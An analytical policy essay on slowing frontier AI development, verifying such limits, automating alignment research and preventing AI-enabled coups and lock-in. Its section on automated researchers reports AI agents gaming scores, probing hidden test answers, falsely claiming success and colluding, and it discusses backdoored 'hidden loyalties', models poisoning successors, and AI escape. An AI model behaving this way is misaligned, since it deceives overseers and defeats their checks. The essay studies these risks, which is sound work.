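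The United States and China also agreed in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on advanced AI. These would let them exchange warnings and discuss limits, but the agreement itself sets none.

The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, as transparency laws. Neither sets a maximum pace for AI progress. In June, Anthropic proposed federal rules that would require large developers to publish a risk report at least every six months and report serious incidents within 15 days. Risk reports would have to be much more frequent during an intelligence explosion.

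Congress had several bills before it but had passed none of them by early December. A Republican and a Democratic representative negotiated the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which the Institute for Law & AI describes as a comprehensive frontier safety bill. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed permanently banning superintelligent AI and pausing work on developing advanced AI until federal rules were in place.

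The November elections improved the chances of an AI law. According to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Democrats won at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They need four more Senate votes to end debate. To override a presidential veto, they would need eleven more votes in the Senate and up to forty more in the House. Wiblin thinks narrower measures, such as requiring companies to prevent the theft of their models, could attract enough support from both parties.

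### What outsiders could verify

Large training runs are the easiest activity to monitor because they use many thousands of chips and a lot of electricity for months. *Verifying international agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes several independent methods that countries could combine, including security features built into chips, monitoring devices that inspectors attach to them, and reports from whistleblowers. Many of these technologies still need development and testing.

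| Limit | What inspectors could examine | What they might miss |
|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | Chips, electricity use and data-centre records | Hidden chips or training split between small sites |
| Use of AI researchers | Usage logs, computing jobs and interviews with staff | Capability research that a company labels as safety work |
| Gain in capability | Scores on tests that outsiders run | Models that recognise tests, or abilities outside the tests |
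| New algorithms | Research records and reports from whistleblowers | Ideas that researchers discuss but don't yet use |

A limit on capability gains also needs a reliable measure. If a regulator capped Anthropic's progress at its earlier rate on the Epoch index, the same data could show a small violation or a very large one, because METR's estimates of the company's speed-up varied so much with the method. A cap measured over six months would be less sensitive to noise than a monthly one, but would allow a rapid burst within the period.

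According to thezvi, OpenAI has proposed tracking another measure, the perplexity of its base models, which shows how well they predict text before post-training. This could help reveal progress in the main training run, but not gains from post-training or better tools.

Embedded evaluators could check records that companies won't publish. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as saying they could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows its stated practices. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, finds that companies haven't given evaluators the same access as employees, partly to protect trade secrets. Access alone also doesn't let the public check the evaluators' conclusions, as the many redactions in METR's assessment of Anthropic show.

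There may also be too few people to do the work. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR has struggled to hire enough researchers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Markup Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that OpenAI's proposal for federal rules is much more detailed about how federal law would override state laws than about how anyone would measure risks, set thresholds or choose assessors.

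A simple test of a promise to slow down is whether outsiders could tell if it were broken. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see when the run starts. An evaluator could record the planned date in advance and check it against the computing logs later. To check the 14-day wait, evaluators would also need to know which research used the new model and for what purpose. Governments could require this access now, even if they don't yet want to limit the pace of development.

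### The case against slowing down

A company that slows down may lose its lead. Edwards and Emberson (2026), cited by Chan and colleagues, estimate that open AI models are four months behind the best closed ones. If the developers of closed models stopped for six months while everyone else kept the same pace, the lead would disappear. Working at half speed for six months would shrink it by three months. But rivals might slow down too once they had fewer advances to copy.

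Competition makes voluntary restraint unreliable even if every company wants to slow down. Rodriguez notes that OpenAI has said in its safety framework since 2025 that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar safeguards. A letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) proposes that companies jointly negotiate a framework for pacing AI development that outsiders could verify. But agreements between competitors can break antitrust law, a risk addressed in *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026). Legislation could avoid both problems by imposing the same limits on every frontier developer in the country.

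Foreign rivals are harder to restrain. Amodei would limit China's access to advanced chips and chip-making equipment while seeking an agreement on safety, and these aims may conflict. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper quoted by Alberto, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development. But Wiblin expects stronger export controls to improve America's negotiating position. He also thinks the Chinese government may already be stealing American models.

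Model theft could end American companies' lead at once, whether or not they slow down. Christiano sees weak security as a major obstacle to a later pause, because a company that stopped work on a dangerous model might feel forced to resume if someone stole it. Better security answers part of the objection about rivals, and companies can use a slowdown to build it.

A pause could also be followed by a sudden jump, with no intermediate models for researchers to learn from. Suppose companies can't train larger models for a year, but the compute available for training still grows 4.5-fold and algorithmic efficiency threefold. The first training run after the pause could use 13.5 times as much effective compute as the last one before it, or 4.5 times as much if the pause also stopped algorithmic research.

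Governments could avoid a jump by lifting the limits gradually. If they let effective compute double once every two months, companies would take about 20 months to catch up, because new chips and algorithms would keep arriving. The rules would have to stay in force after the pause, when pressure to remove them might be strongest.

Chan and colleagues warn that badly designed rules might let officials slow AI research everywhere except at a company they favour. Fixed thresholds, published reasons and appeals to a court would make this harder. The danger remains if no law is passed, because officials may use older powers instead. The Institute for Law & AI wants legislation partly because powers not designed for frontier AI can leave the affected company without due process.

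Companies might also influence the rules. HotAir argues that Amodei's system would rely on organisations with close ties to Anthropic. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, quoted by Common Dreams, likes many of Amodei's proposals but says the only federal bill Anthropic has supported would have restricted the government's power to block dangerous models. Regulators could reduce these conflicts of interest by choosing and paying evaluators themselves, and legislators can judge Anthropic by the bills it supports.

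The most direct drawback of delay is that cures and other benefits arrive later. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Nick Bostrom considers only people alive today and compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. He concludes that even a high risk of catastrophe can be worth accepting, because everyone alive will otherwise die eventually. In many of the cases he considers, the best plan is to develop very capable AI quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. He also warns that badly designed pauses could do more harm than good.

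Suppose superintelligence had a 20% chance of killing everyone and would otherwise save everyone still alive when it arrived. About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year, so waiting a year would deny those people an 80% chance of being saved, a loss equivalent to about 0.6% of the population. On this simplified calculation, the delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of catastrophe by more than about 0.6 percentage points, for example from 20% to 19%.

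This favours delaying while safety research is making good progress, and ending the delay when another year would bring too little further progress. Giving extra weight to people who are ill now would raise the amount of progress needed to justify waiting, while counting future generations would lower it. A delay needn't hold up every benefit, since, as Rodriguez points out, people could keep using today's models, including for medical research, while companies stopped building more powerful ones.

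Bostrom's late pause would give safety researchers the most help from AI. But the company would then have a system that other countries want to steal and that might try to escape. Christiano argues that development should slow down now because companies need better security and risk assessment before they have such a system, or they may be unable to stop when it matters most.

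## Using automated researchers to make AI safer

A pause does more for safety if AI systems can do much of the safety research. Even if development never slows down, companies could assign a large share of their automated researchers to alignment, security and defence to help safety keep up as AI systems become more capable.

Human safety researchers alone probably couldn't keep up with an intelligence explosion, which could put the equivalent of millions of researchers to work on making AI more capable. According to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, the number of full-time researchers working on catastrophic risks from AI grew sixfold between the release of GPT-1 and 2025, but only to about 600.

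OpenAI researchers outlined a plan of this kind in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They would take the first model that can automate alignment research and align it well enough to do that work safely. The model would then work out how to align far more capable ones.

Joe Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* describes the strategy as a contest between two feedback loops. In one, more capable AI systems speed up progress in capabilities. In the other, people use AI systems that are already safe to use to improve alignment, risk assessment and ways of slowing down, which makes it safe to use more capable ones. The safety loop has to outpace the capability loop or restrain it. Carlsmith now works at Anthropic, one of the companies that expect to depend on this strategy.

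### Conditions for the strategy

For automated safety research to help, AI systems have to become useful for it before they can overpower people. Carlsmith calls the range of ability between these two points the "sweet spot". Better security widens it, because a system that can't escape or obtain extra chips has fewer ways to do harm. He accepts that the range may not exist, or that progress may be so fast that companies pass through it before they can use it.

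People also have to be able to tell good safety research from bad. Otherwise they can't train AI systems to do good research or know which results to act on.

Finally, companies have to reserve enough compute for safety research. Suppose a company's chips can run 100,000 automated researchers, and 1% of them work on safety. Raising that share to 20% would give safety research 20 times as much labour. Even if capabilities progress were proportional to labour, it would slow by only about a fifth. The company would also have to reserve chips for safety experiments.

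### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 an open research problem: how to train a strong model when its only teacher is a weaker one. The weak model stands in for people, who may have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The agents proposed methods, ran experiments and shared their findings on a forum. Their score was the share of the performance gap that a method recovered:

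score = (student − teacher) ÷ (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is how well the strong model does when it learns from correct answers. Suppose the teacher gets 60% of questions right and the ceiling is 80%. A score of 0.23 means the student gets about 65% right, and 0.97 means about 79%.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, with 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000.

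The agents had developed their methods on a test of which chatbot replies people prefer. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method also scored 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. The second-best scored 0.75 in mathematics but made coding worse. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production systems, they found no statistically significant improvement. This is only weak evidence that such methods fail on large models, because they tried just one, in a simple form.

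The agents also cheated. One noticed that the most common answer to a math problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and had the student choose that answer. Others worked out hidden test answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. The researchers disqualified these entries, but they hadn't predicted any of the tricks, and the agents found new ones after each fix.

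People had given each agent a different research direction, which helped a lot. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter Import AI (2026) that choosing these directions was the only meaningful role left to people in the project.

### Ten measurable failures

A larger experiment in August tested whether agents still need that guidance (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*). Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on ten problems, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), invasion of privacy and vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards). Thirty runs that started from a human researcher's idea did no better than thirty in which the agents chose their own direction.

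Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. In each attempt, they trained a small open model for about half an hour on one chip. The researchers scored each attempt on three to five public tests by how much of the gap to a perfect score it closed. They combined the results with a geometric mean, so a method that greatly improved two test scores but left a third unchanged got zero overall. They rejected methods that damaged the model's general abilities, used test data or copied answers from a stronger model.

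Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the problem. For all ten problems, the leading method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the ten problems. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake it. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, while six researchers' proposals averaged 20%. The lead was much smaller over the best of those six proposals. Anthropic reports that the agents' best method did 20% better.

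The comparison was also unequal because the human researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while each automated result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the results as evidence that agents can find promising methods for people to refine. The agents cost about $4 an hour in model fees, compared with $150 for a researcher, so even many failed attempts are affordable.

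Another trial came closer to the original plan, in which each model helps align a stronger successor. Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 ways to align an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, it had closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. But Sonnet optimised its methods for the same automated audit that produced these scores. The researchers also didn't check whether the improvement would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

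### What these tasks leave out

Both experiments used problems where results could be scored. Much alignment research has no reliable score, because nobody can safely give a powerful AI system a real chance to seize control and see what it does. Researchers have to infer what it would do from substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the British government's AI Security Institute call such judgements hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks. These tasks have no clear criteria for success, and people make systematic mistakes when judging them. Their examples include deciding what an experiment implies about a future model and combining many uncertain results into one estimate of risk.

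In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith makes a similar distinction between empirical and conceptual research. He is optimistic about automating empirical research because people have a good record of evaluating ordinary science. Conceptual work is harder to check because people often have little to rely on except their own reasoning. He hopes that a huge amount of automated empirical research would produce better ways to check conceptual work.

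That research would also have to cover failures nobody yet knows how to measure, such as very rare ones. Some may appear only when an agent works for days. Five agents can make 150 attempts in two days when training takes half an hour, but only five if each attempt takes two days. Chen and colleagues warn that alignment could therefore improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

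### How wrong results could get through

Automated safety research could fail even if the AI systems aren't trying to sabotage it. Developers train models partly on human approval, which teaches the models to avoid mistakes that people notice, so the mistakes that remain are likely to be ones that reviewers miss. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. Reviewers can catch these failures fairly easily, but they would find it much harder to catch false conclusions about a future model's motives.

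The problem grows with the amount of work agents produce. Suppose they produce 1,000 results a month, of which 50 contain a serious error. If reviewers can check 100 results chosen at random and find every error in them, about 45 errors get through. If output rises to 10,000 results with the same error rate and the same number of reviewers, about 495 errors get through.

Many results that agree can also give false confidence. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a new model is scheming, meaning it secretly pursues its own aims. Ten studies clear it. Each study would always clear a safe model, but would also clear a scheming model half the time. If the studies' errors are independent, the chance that the model is scheming falls to about 0.1%. If all ten depend on the same assumption and are right or wrong together, they provide no more evidence than one study, and the chance falls only to 33%.

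Copies of one model share the same training and may make the same mistakes, so they are poor checks on one another. They may also cooperate when they are supposed to work separately, as OpenAI's agents did in the Hugging Face incident in July. In August, OpenAI tightened isolation, network access and permissions across its research systems, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

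Mistakes matter more when each model helps to judge its successor. Scientists usually correct their errors through further experiments, but a company that wrongly clears a dangerous model may not get another chance. If each assessment has an independent 5% chance of making this mistake, the chance of at least one such mistake over ten generations is about 40%. A misaligned model could also deliberately "poison" the development of its successors, as Chan and colleagues put it. People who had stopped doing the research themselves might no longer have the skills to notice.

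### Evidence for each step

Companies can hand over the work in stages, and should need stronger evidence for each one.

| Stage | Role of AI | Role of people | Evidence needed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistance | Writes code, runs experiments and searches for methods | Choose the questions and interpret the results | Agents can't escape or change their scores, and methods work on hidden tests |
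| Work under review | Does most of the research, including choosing questions | Check results and decide what to act on | Reviewers reliably catch planted errors, and results hold up on new models |
| Reliance on AI judgement | Decides which evidence to trust and whether a successor is safe | Set aims and keep the power to stop the work | AI judgements prove right on hard questions with known answers, and several unrelated methods indicate that the system is honest |

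Bowkis and colleagues propose experiments that could supply some of this evidence. One team could have an agent hide errors in research papers while a second team, with AI help, tries to find them. If the second team found 60 of 100 planted errors, reviewers would probably miss at least 40% of real ones, which may be subtler. Researchers could also give an AI system the records of a half-finished project and compare its next steps with what the original team did and found. The project would have to be too recent for its outcome to be in the system's training data.

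At the last stage, people may no longer be able to judge the system's results, so they would also need evidence about how and why it produces them. Carlsmith points out that people already judge colleagues both by reading their work and by knowing that they are honestly trying to get it right. The second kind of evidence is harder to get for AI.

One way to improve checking is to break a difficult judgement into smaller ones, for example by having two AI systems debate a claim until a person has to settle only a single point. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that existing methods like this are enough, because some of the smaller judgements will still be difficult and the methods don't show how to combine answers that may share the same error.

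A company could set out its evidence in a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The practice comes from safety-critical industries. For automated research, a company should make the case before training a model and update the case before using the model internally. A case made only before public release would come too late if the model had already helped to build its successor.

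The 2026 experiments support using AI as an assistant, and letting it automate work on problems with good tests as long as the results are reviewed. They don't justify relying on AI to judge whether its successors are safe.

### The objection that useful systems are already dangerous

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute object to the whole sequence. They think an AI system able to solve alignment would already be able to overpower people, so people would have to align it before they could safely ask for its help. Carlsmith reports that, as of early 2024, the two thought people should first enhance human intelligence and then leave alignment to the smarter humans. That could take a long time, so it would probably require a sustained global pause.

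The main reply is that the first automated researcher only has to match top human experts, not be superintelligent, because many fast copies could then do far more research than people can. Carlsmith argues that aligning such a system can't be harder than aligning a superintelligence, and is probably much easier. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic and previously co-led OpenAI's team, also calls this a "much easier" goal, according to Transformer.

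Security can also make up for some uncertainty about a system's motives. People can use a system they don't fully trust if it has no realistic way to take over and they can check what it produces.

These replies are convincing for limited tasks. Today's agents have already improved safety training without being able to take over the world. But thousands of expert-level copies working together could be much more dangerous than one. Aligning a superintelligence may also need new concepts that even many expert-level researchers wouldn't find. Carlsmith accepts that this is possible. Even then, automated research might produce evidence of how hard the problem is, which could help persuade governments to stop.

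### Defence outside the laboratories

AI can also make the rest of the world harder to attack and better at making decisions. Carlsmith says Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt take a similar view. Some of these uses may be possible sooner than automated alignment research, because they might work with less capable systems.

- **Cybersecurity.** AI systems could find and repair weaknesses, and prove mathematically that important code has certain security properties. This would make it harder for a rogue AI system to escape or take over other computers.
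- **Biosecurity.** AI could help develop cheap, rapid tests for disease, better protective equipment and faster ways to design vaccines.
- **Forecasting.** Developers can train and judge AI forecasters on events whose outcomes soon become known. This record would be less informative about rare catastrophes or events decades away.
- **Negotiation.** AI systems could search for terms that both sides prefer to no agreement, and help design ways to verify compliance. Two governments negotiating a limit on training runs might need both.
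- **Government decisions.** AI advisers could test a proposed law for loopholes or estimate the effects of export controls. Officials would need advisers from more than one developer, because a single model could give every department the same bad advice.

Some of these tools would also help attackers. Attackers can use a system that finds software weaknesses to exploit them, so defenders need access early enough to fix them. Carlsmith also considers using AI to shut down dangerous projects, through cyberattacks or even military force. He calls the military role one of the scariest applications of the strategy.

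## Preventing one company, state or group from taking power

AI systems that faithfully follow orders are still dangerous if the people giving the orders want to escape every check on their power. An intelligence explosion could put such people far ahead of everyone else, and it could let them act without the many people whose help they need today.

### How acceleration enlarges a lead

Suppose a company is three months ahead of its closest rival when its research becomes ten times as fast. By the time the rival reaches the point where the acceleration began, the company will have made as much progress as it would in thirty months at today's pace. If its research becomes four times as fast, which is near the middle of the planning range given earlier, the figure is twelve months.

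The table shows two companies that each speed up tenfold at the same level of capability and stop after ten years' worth of progress because software has reached its limits. Progress is measured in months at today's pace, starting from that level.

| Months since the leader sped up | Leader | Follower | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −3 | 3 |
| 1 | 10 | −2 | 12 |
| 3 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| 12 | 120 | 90 | 30 |
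| 15 | 120 | 120 | 0 |

The follower is always three months behind in calendar time, but it eventually catches up completely. The leader keeps its advantage only if it uses those fifteen months to do something its rivals can't undo, such as disabling their data centres or taking over a government.

Current leads are a few months long. Edwards and Emberson estimate that open models are four months behind the best closed ones. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, report that two of their critics, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, think the United States and China are probably only months apart and therefore doubt that either could gain a decisive advantage. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that fully automated research could turn a short lead into an overwhelming one. Their argument holds if the leader speeds up as much as they expect. Comparisons of released models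 may also miss a lead that a company has in unreleased ones.

### What shrinks a lead

If rivals can reproduce each advance a month after the leader makes it, then at the tenfold pace they stay ten months of progress behind instead of thirty. Ideas spread through publications, staff who change jobs, and released models, whose answers competitors can use as training data. Much less would spread from a company that kept its models private and relied on AI systems for research.

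A rival can catch up with the leader in a day by stealing its AI software, and Hendrycks and Khoja call security at most AI companies "remarkably lax". But with a tenth of the leader's chips, the rival could run only a tenth as many AI researchers. The leader would soon pull ahead again, because under Forethought's median assumption about parallel research, the rival's software would improve only about half as fast, even before counting the experiments it lacked the chips to run.

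Open models give everyone else an alternative if one group controls the most advanced AI. If AI progress becomes ten times faster than it is today, a four-month lag will equal forty months of progress at today's pace. If open-model developers don't speed up at all, after a year they will be more than nine years behind by the same measure. Chan and colleagues note that the spread of AI could help preserve checks on power, but open models can only do this if they keep up reasonably well.

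The time it takes to build physical things also slows the leader down. If a new weapon needs a factory that takes two years to build, a rival that completes the same design three months later can have its own factory three months after the leader's. Cyberattacks and persuasion avoid this delay because they don't need factories. Chan and colleagues single out cyberspace as an area where a state might turn a modest lead into a decisive one. They also warn that people with secret access to the best AI systems could use those systems to persuade key decision-makers.

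### Why people's cooperation matters

Even dictators need soldiers, police and officials to carry out their orders, and these people can refuse orders that robots and AI officials might obey. During the Soviet coup attempt of August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days.

People can also expose a plot. If a plot needs 1,000 people and each has an independent 1% chance of revealing it, it will almost certainly be exposed. If AI systems do most of the work and the plot needs only ten people, it has about a 90% chance of staying secret.

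AI researchers provide the same kind of check inside companies. Their employers have to take their objections seriously, such as July's open letter on pacing AI research, partly because the researchers would be hard to replace. Once AI systems can do their work, executives could ignore the researchers or fire them, and fewer people would know what the company was doing.

To seize power, a group might need only enough drones to control a capital and enough AI officials to keep the government running while people went on strike. It wouldn't have to automate a whole army or civil service.

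### Three routes to a coup

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways AI could make such a seizure possible in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025).

In the first, leaders openly deploy AI systems that are loyal to them personally. A president might replace soldiers with robots that obey even the president's illegal orders. The head of an AI company could build an AI workforce that answers to no one else.

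The second route is a hidden loyalty, where someone at an AI developer trains a system to behave normally while secretly serving one person or group. If that system helps to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them. A government might later install these systems throughout its armed forces without knowing whom they serve.

The third is exclusive access to the best systems. If a developer's chips could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, an executive who diverted 1% of the chips would have the equivalent of tens of thousands of experts to plan a coup, design weapons or break into computer networks. The AI systems would not have to go against the company, because the executive could be the person whose instructions they were supposed to follow.

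| Route | Safeguards | How failure would show |
|---|---|---|
| Systems loyal to one leader | Systems must obey the law, several suppliers provide military AI, and legislators can inspect its instructions | A leader's office gains sole control of updates, or removes legal limits from the instructions |
| Hidden loyalties | Outsiders audit training data and models, and nobody can change training alone | Logs have gaps, training data change without explanation, or a model favours one person's interests in tests |
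| Exclusive access | Several people must approve large internal uses, and courts, legislators and auditors get comparable systems | The gap between internal and shared systems widens, or a lot of compute goes to work that auditors can't see |

Auditors are unlikely to find a hidden loyalty by testing behaviour alone. If it affects a model's behaviour in only one in a million situations, 100,000 random tests have less than a 10% chance of revealing it. Auditors therefore need to see how the company trained the model and who changed the process. Using several suppliers helps only if their systems don't descend from the same compromised model. Three military systems built on the same base model could all have the same hidden loyalty.

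Safeguards against exclusive access carry a risk, because each additional user could misuse or leak a powerful system. Giving access to a legislature and a few independent auditors is safer than publishing the model, but the wider public also needs some way to check the government. Chan and colleagues suggest giving citizens and civil society timely access to AI systems that can help them detect, document and contest unlawful uses of AI. They also suggest that governments share key information about their own AI systems with the public.

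### The incentive to strike first

A state that expects a rival to become unbeatable may attack while it still can. If it considers domination by the rival five times as bad as the harm from attacking, and an attack would certainly prevent domination, it has reason to attack once it thinks the chance of domination is above 20%. It might be wrong about that chance, and a promise of peace from its rival probably wouldn't reassure it.

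*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes turning this danger into a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. States would threaten to sabotage any rival project that was making a bid for dominance. They would start with spying and covert cyberattacks that damage training runs, and could escalate to open cyberattacks and finally to physical attacks on data centres. Fear of losing its project is supposed to keep each state from making such a bid.

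The name alludes to mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers deter an attack by threatening to retaliate. The sabotage, however, would come before the rival had attacked anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. They think sabotage is feasible because advanced AI depends on fragile chip supply chains and on data centres too large and hot to hide easily underground.

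To keep a small dispute from becoming a war, states would explain in advance which activities they might sabotage and how they would escalate. They would mainly try to deter what the proposal calls an "intelligence recursion", meaning fully autonomous AI research. They would also avoid protecting their own projects so heavily that rivals thought they were preparing to seek dominance, and would let others verify what they were doing.

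### Would deterrence by sabotage work?

**States may not be able to see what their rivals are doing.** *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) makes this its central objection. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes any race dangerous, whether or not states adopt their proposal, and that inspections would improve visibility. Both points are true, but a threat can't deter work that a rival expects to keep secret, and a software intelligence explosion would be especially easy to hide.

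Poor visibility also causes false alarms. If there is a 10% chance that a rival has automated its research, and spies are right 90% of the time whether or not it has, half of all alarms will be false.

**The threat may not change a determined rival's choice.** Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) object in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that a state loses its programme whether it stops voluntarily or is sabotaged, so it might as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that repeated sabotage would still slow the project, and that defending against it would use up resources. If the rival carried on anyway, other states would have clear evidence of its intentions. A state that stops can also use its data centres for something else, while one that is physically attacked may lose them.

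**There may be too little time to respond.** David Abecassis, another critic, argues that automated research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections range from months to years. Forethought's retraining calculations, which usually gave more than seven months, support the longer estimate. But in that time a state would have to detect the work, agree on a response and carry it out, all while its rival's advantage grew.

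**Sabotage could start a war.** Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive" and warn that a state might attack too early because of poor intelligence about a rival. Hendrycks and Khoja regard sabotage as self-defence against a rival's bid for total dominance, but even if they are right, the rival may not see an attack on its territory that way. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might choose outright war if it lost hope of sabotaging or stealing its rivals' systems.

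Critics also complain that the threshold for sabotage is vague. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that deterrence can work without an exact threshold, since the United States has never said precisely which cyberattacks would provoke a nuclear response. But vagueness is riskier when the forbidden activity develops gradually. AI already does much of the work in AI research, and two governments could sincerely disagree about when that research had become fully autonomous.

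Other researchers would rely less on threats. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the American AI industry more resilient, so that rivals have less to gain from attacking it. This conflicts with deterrence by sabotage, which depends on every project remaining vulnerable. Ordinary security also conflicts with it, because measures that protect a data centre from thieves make it harder to sabotage the centre through its networks.

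The threat of sabotage is therefore too unreliable to be the main safeguard. States could still use the proposal's less dangerous parts, such as telling one another which projects alarm them and allowing inspections. Chan and colleagues also recommend war games, which could show officials how easily a false alarm might escalate.

### Companies, a national project or an international one

Who builds the most powerful systems affects all of these dangers.

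| Arrangement | Danger it lowers | Danger it raises |
|---|---|---|
| Competing companies | One group controls every advanced system | Companies cut corners on safety, can't easily pause together, and give thieves more targets |
| One national project | Domestic competition forces developers to rush | A president or project leader seizes power, or a rival state attacks the project |
| A joint international project | Member states fear one another's secret progress and strike first | A single leadership gains power over the whole world, or members steal the technology and leave |

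In 2024 a commission that advises Congress proposed an American "Manhattan Project" for advanced AI, modelled on the secret programme that built the atomic bomb. Hendrycks and colleagues object that rivals would try to stop it. A huge facility would be hard to hide, and its purpose would give them a strong reason to sabotage it. A joint international project, often compared to the European physics laboratory CERN, would give its members less reason to attack, but countries left out might feel just as threatened.

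Competition protects against a seizure of power only while the competitors stay close. Even if five companies are within three months of one another today, the first to speed up tenfold could soon have systems thirty months ahead of the rest. It would not need an official monopoly to gain that lead, and it might face less public oversight than a national project would.

Central control makes it easier to slow AI development. If each of five companies has an independent 90% chance of honouring a pause, the chance that all of them do is only 59%, compared with 90% for a single project with the same reliability. But whoever could stop that project could probably also direct it. If they used it to stage a coup, there would be no comparable system elsewhere to resist them, and the coup might never be reversed.

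Governments can ease this tension by separating the power to stop AI development from the power to use its results. A regulator could have the authority to halt training at every company but not to run the models itself. Large increases in automated research could require approval from several independent bodies, so that no single official could secretly exempt a favoured company. Requiring several approvals would also delay more safe projects by mistake. If three bodies each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly blocking a safe project, there is about a 27% chance that at least one will block it.

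Companies competing under shared limits on pace seem safer than a single project, provided the limits hold and a regulator can stop the companies but not command them. The regulator would also have to watch the gap between companies. It could keep any lead below six months of progress at today's pace by requiring the leader to share its advances or wait for the others. If progress were ten times faster, the regulator would have about 18 days to act before a new six-month gap opened.

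## Which lasting decisions to postpone and which to make early

A group that seized power during an intelligence explosion might keep it far longer than any past ruler. Decisions that governments make openly and with good intentions, such as how to divide resources in space or what rights to give AI systems, could also become permanent. Postponing these decisions gives people time to learn more, but some good agreements are possible only early.

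### How decisions could become permanent

*AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, defines lock-in as a sharp drop in uncertainty about the long run. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do almost any intellectual work people can.) After a lock-in, some feature of society that could have turned out in many ways has only a few likely outcomes left. The feature may keep changing. For example, if one country came to dominate the world, its government might change many times, but the future would still depend heavily on which country it was.

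William MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) summarises their main mechanism. Suppose a world government wants its constitution to last forever. It trains an AI system whose goal is to enforce the constitution, and builds military and police robots that obey this system. It stores copies of the system in several places so no single disaster can destroy them all. Working copies may drift from their original goals as they learn, so the government regularly reloads the original to check them. Two countries could make a treaty permanent in the same way if each could verify that the other's robots would obey the treaty.

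Past regimes have also changed because people die. MacAskill imagines that Stalin could have copied his own mind, or trained an AI system to imitate him, and filled the army, the police and the Politburo with the copies. Rulers could also design AI citizens who sincerely support them. Even a democracy might build AI systems that share its current moral views, and so prevent new generations from correcting the mistakes of older ones.

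The first claims in space could last because nobody could overturn them. The sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches Earth, so a country that captured much of it could outgrow all its rivals. MacAskill thinks star systems beyond our own may be much easier to defend than to attack. If so, whoever settled them first could keep them indefinitely. He estimates that minutes or hours of the sun's total output could send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies.

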